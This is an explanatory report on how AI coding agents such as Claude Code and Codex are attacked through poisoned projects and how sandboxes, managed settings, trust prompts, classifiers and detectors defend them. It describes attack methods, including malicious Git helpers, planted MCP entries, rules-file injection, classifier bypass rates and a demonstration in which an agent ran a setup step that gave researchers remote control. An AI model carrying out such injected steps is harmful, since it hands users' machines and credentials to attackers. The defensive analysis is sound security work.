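On a developer's own machine, Codex runs the model's commands without network access by default and lets them write only to the project and temporary folders. OpenAI (2026) describes a looser setup for its own staff, which allows expected sites, blocks a public text-sharing site and asks for approval before contacting unfamiliar sites.

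A list of permitted sites stops malware from contacting an attacker's own server, but attackers can use popular services instead. The Miasma worm uploaded stolen keys to public GitHub repositories, and few development teams could block GitHub.

The restriction also has to cover every program involved. Codex's sandbox applies to commands the model issues, but the malicious Git helpers in GitSpawn ran outside it. Limiting the whole virtual machine avoids this gap, as does having the operating system supervise everything the agent starts, which is the approach grith sells. In grith's own test, a Git helper tried to copy a decoy login key. The product refused two of the helper's file operations and paused its attempt to read the key until a person decided whether to allow it.

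Restricting which files an agent can write to makes it harder for injected text to add malicious settings. Codex treats a project's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders as read-only, so a manipulated model cannot add a hook or MCP server there without leaving the sandbox. OpenAI's list of protected folders does not include `.vscode`, so a developer who opens the same project in an editor still has to check that folder for unwanted changes.

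Permissions for commands are often broader than they look. A rule that approves every Python command in advance lets the agent run any Python program. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active terminal users had written their own rules for approving shell commands, and that many of these rules were this broad. Claude Code ignores such rules while its classifier is reviewing actions, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

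### Settings that a project cannot override

Organisations can install managed settings on every developer's machine. Anthropic's *Managed settings* explains that in Claude Code these take precedence over user and project settings. Administrators can use them to disable the mode that bypasses approvals or to block outdated versions, which is useful because many flaws have a known fixed version. Separate settings restrict Claude Code to the organisation's permission rules and the organisation's list of allowed MCP servers. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* describes another that blocks hooks from users and projects.

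If an administrator turns on the MCP lock without supplying a list of allowed servers, every server still loads unless another list blocks it.

Codex has similar controls. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* says that an MCP server must match an approved entry in both name and identity. For a local server, the identity is the command that starts it, and the documentation does not mention checking the command's arguments. An administrator should therefore approve a dedicated program, as in OpenAI's example, instead of a general one like Python, whose arguments determine which script it runs.

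Claude Code and Codex can also run without an administrator's policy if it fails to load. Claude Code does not start if the managed settings file is not valid JSON, but it starts without that file's policies if the operating system denies it permission to read the file. Codex can download its policy from OpenAI's servers, and it continues without that policy if the download fails and there is no valid saved copy. Installing the policy as a file on each machine avoids the need for a download.

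Managed settings stop an attacker who controls only a project from weakening the settings they cover. They apply only to their own product, so Claude Code's have no effect on Codex, the editor or a developer's own Git commands. A developer with administrator rights can also edit the managed settings.

### What vendors can build in

The simplest design change is to load nothing from a project until the user accepts the trust prompt. Anthropic applied this to MCP servers and network requests after Check Point's reports, and its documentation says that permission rules supplied by a repository also take effect only after the user accepts. Refusing the prompt then has a real effect, but only if the change covers every program that starts before the user answers. A vendor can easily lose this protection, as happened when the Git flaw came back in Claude Code 2.1.193.

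Coding agents still run Git after the user accepts, so vendors also need to clean Git's settings on each background call. In grith's test, Git's 2022 protection did not stop the helper program from running, but blanking the setting that named it on each call did. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reports that Manifold Security recommends this for all background calls. Other Git settings can still name a program to run, so vendors need both changes.

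Vendors can also make their tools reject dangerous values in project files, as Claude Code does with the mode that bypasses approvals. Lists of forbidden settings are never complete, so it is safer to list the few settings that a project may change and block the rest. New settings then stay blocked until someone has considered them. The drawback is that teams sharing unusual configurations would have to set them up on each machine.

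Finally, an approval should apply only to what the user saw. Codex stores a hash of each hook, which enforces this for the hook's definition but not for the scripts it runs. The destination of an edit matters too. *GhostApproval and the Coding-Agent Supply Chain* (clinesec) describes a flaw in six vendors' coding agents that let a link inside a project redirect an approved edit to a file elsewhere. Anthropic declined to call this a vulnerability because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. But AppSec Santa (2026) notes that current versions of Claude Code resolve the real destination before writing. That is the right behaviour whoever was at fault, because users can't judge an edit sensibly when the prompt hides the file's real location.

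### The cost of asking too often

Approval prompts depend on people reading them, and Anthropic's data suggest that most people don't read them closely. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The approval rate alone is weak evidence, because most of those commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently do review things when it seems worth their time.

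Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). Claude Code's classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

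Only six of the commands that the testers refused got past the classifier. A team that used both checks would have stopped 943 commands, six more than with the classifier alone, but would have had to answer every prompt.

The testers were not working on their own machines, so developers may do better when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also benefits from this result, because it wanted to make the classifier its default. Still, the gap is so large that the conclusion would probably hold in a fairer test. Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses all approvals.

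These figures support asking users for approval rarely, and only about things that matter. Codex's default comes close to this, since it lets the model work freely inside the sandbox and asks when a command needs to leave it. Vendors who respond to each new flaw by adding another approval prompt may make the existing prompts less effective.

In tests that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran for Anthropic, the classifier still missed 7% of synthetic attacks after improvements. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger says works 80% of the time. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a harder test of an early version, in which the classifier missed 81% of the risky actions. That test used deliberately ambiguous requests, and many of the actions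 were file edits that never reached the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Why a good detector produces mostly false alarms

Few of the files that a scanner checks are malicious, so even an accurate scanner can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company has 10,000 rules files, of which 10 are malicious, and its detector catches 90% of malicious files and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It would flag 9 malicious files and about 500 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but most of the detectors tested on rules files had a false-alarm rate higher than 5%.

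- Real attacks flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- Harmless files flagged: 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

The detector raises about 509 alarms, but only 9 (1.8%) are real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take 42 hours, and one malicious file would still be missed because the detector didn't flag it. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 0.09% of the harmless files.

Running a second detector on the flagged files helps less than it seems to, because detectors tend to wrongly flag the same harmless files. If the second detector were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would leave about 8 real attacks and 25 false alarms. In an argument summarised by tl;dr sec, Joshua Waldrep of PipeLab points out that false alarms in practice come from harmless material that resembles an attack, such as a security advisory that quotes an injection. A vendor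 that tests its detector only on ordinary files will therefore report a lower false-alarm rate than its customers get.

The same detector is much more useful where attacks are common. If a company checks 100 files from unknown senders and 10 are malicious, the detector raises nine real alarms and four or five false ones. Scanners therefore work best after something else has narrowed the search, for example to files from outside the company.

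### How much resistant models help

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each, against the July 2026 versions of Claude Code and Codex. With the classifier on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Repeated attempts at one scenario are not independent, so the uncertainty should be calculated from the 72 scenarios. With no successes among them, up to 4% of similar scenarios could still work.

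The test is also a weak measure of the classifier, because even without it, in the mode that bypasses approvals, only 0.09% of attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded. The effect is easier to see in Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, where an automatic reviewer reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer, so the comparison between the companies may be out of date.

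The attack texts were optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so none was adapted to the models in the test. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) cites a January 2026 review of 78 studies, which found that attackers can get past many published defences by tailoring their text to them. A determined attacker would do better than this test suggests, though probably not by enough to undo the progress since 2025.

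The scenarios placed the attacker's words in tool results and web pages, so they leave open how these models treat a poisoned rules file.

### One unfamiliar project, checked five ways

Suppose a consultant receives a project from a new client as a zip archive. It contains five traps, each of a kind that researchers have demonstrated:

- The **rules file** tells the agent, in plain visible text, to use an "in-house version" of a common package. The attacker controls that version.
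- The **agent settings** change an environment variable so that Claude Code finds the project's own fake copy of Git before the real one.
- The **MCP entry** is called `linter` and starts a script from the project.
- The **editor task** runs when somebody opens the folder.
- The **Git directory** contains a setting that names a helper program.

| Check | Rules file | Agent settings | MCP entry | Editor task | Git directory |
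|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for invisible characters | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Search for settings that start programs | Missed | Found | Found | Found | Missed |
| Clean copy made with Git | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains | Removed |
| Refusing trust | Depends on the agent | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked if the editor asks | Blocked in fixed versions |
| Claude Code's managed locks | No effect | No effect on this setting | Blocked if not on the list | No effect | No effect |
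| Classifier that reviews the model's actions | May catch it | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Disposable environment | Contained until the code leaves | Contained | Contained | Contained | Contained |

The search for settings, published by Datadog Security Labs, looks through the agents' and editors' configuration folders for words that can start a program. It does not cover `.git` or a rules file in the main folder. Datadog warns that an empty result does not prove a project safe, since an attacker needs only one hiding place that the reviewer misses.

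The Git directory has the easiest remedy. Because a clone leaves out the original's configuration and hooks, Git's manual recommends making a clean copy of an untrusted repository with `git clone --no-local`. Git's default refusal to work in another user's repository doesn't help here, because the consultant owns the files they unpack. The manual notes that cloning from an untrusted folder also carries some risk, so it is best to make the copy inside the disposable environment. The copy leaves out uncommitted files, but the other four traps survive if the attacker committed them.

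The consultant should then read the four remaining files as raw text and delete the settings, the MCP entry and the task unless the work needs them. The rules file is harder to judge, because a client might well have an in-house package. The consultant can ask the client and compare the packages in the finished code with an approved list. The disposable environment protects the consultant's keys throughout, but the finished code is meant to leave it. If that code imports the attacker's package, the package will run wherever the client uses the code.

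### When the project looks clean

A project may be unsafe even if a reviewer finds none of these traps. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, written for 0DIN, Mozilla's security programme for AI systems. They built a repository that looked like an ordinary tool for publishing applications and asked Claude Code to get it running.

Claude Code read the setup notes and installed the required packages. When it tried to use the tool, it got an error message with a command to initialise the tool first. Many legitimate programs behave this way. Claude Code ran the command, which started a setup script. The script looked up a text record in DNS, the internet's directory of site names, and ran its contents as a command. This gave the researchers remote control of the machine with the developer's permissions. The terminal displayed two routine messages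 about the setup.

The harmful command was never in the repository. A code scanner would find a script that looks up a name, and a network monitor would record an ordinary DNS query. Claude Code was following a documented setup step to do what the user had asked, so the attack needed no prompt injection in the usual sense.

Hall and Engelbrecht slightly overstate their case when they say that every file passes review. The setup script visibly executes text it has just downloaded, and a careful reviewer would question that. But many legitimate installers do the same, so the reviewer would have to decide whether this one was malicious without seeing what it would download. The researchers describe a single demonstration and give no success rate.

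One proposed defence is for agents to show the user what a setup command will really run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts download. Showing the scripts is practical, but showing the downloads is harder because a script can download something different a moment later. The agent would have to save the downloaded text and run exactly that copy, and even then the copy could download more.

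Restricting network access would have stopped the demonstration more reliably. With the network off, the script could not have looked up its command. A list of permitted sites might still have allowed the lookup if it left DNS open, but it would have kept the resulting program from connecting to the researchers' server. In a disposable environment, the researchers would have gained control of a machine with nothing on it.

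But a clean trial run in such an environment would not make the project safe to use elsewhere. The attacker can change the DNS record without touching the repository, so the script could fetch a harmless command during the test and a malicious one after the developer moves the project to a machine with real credentials.
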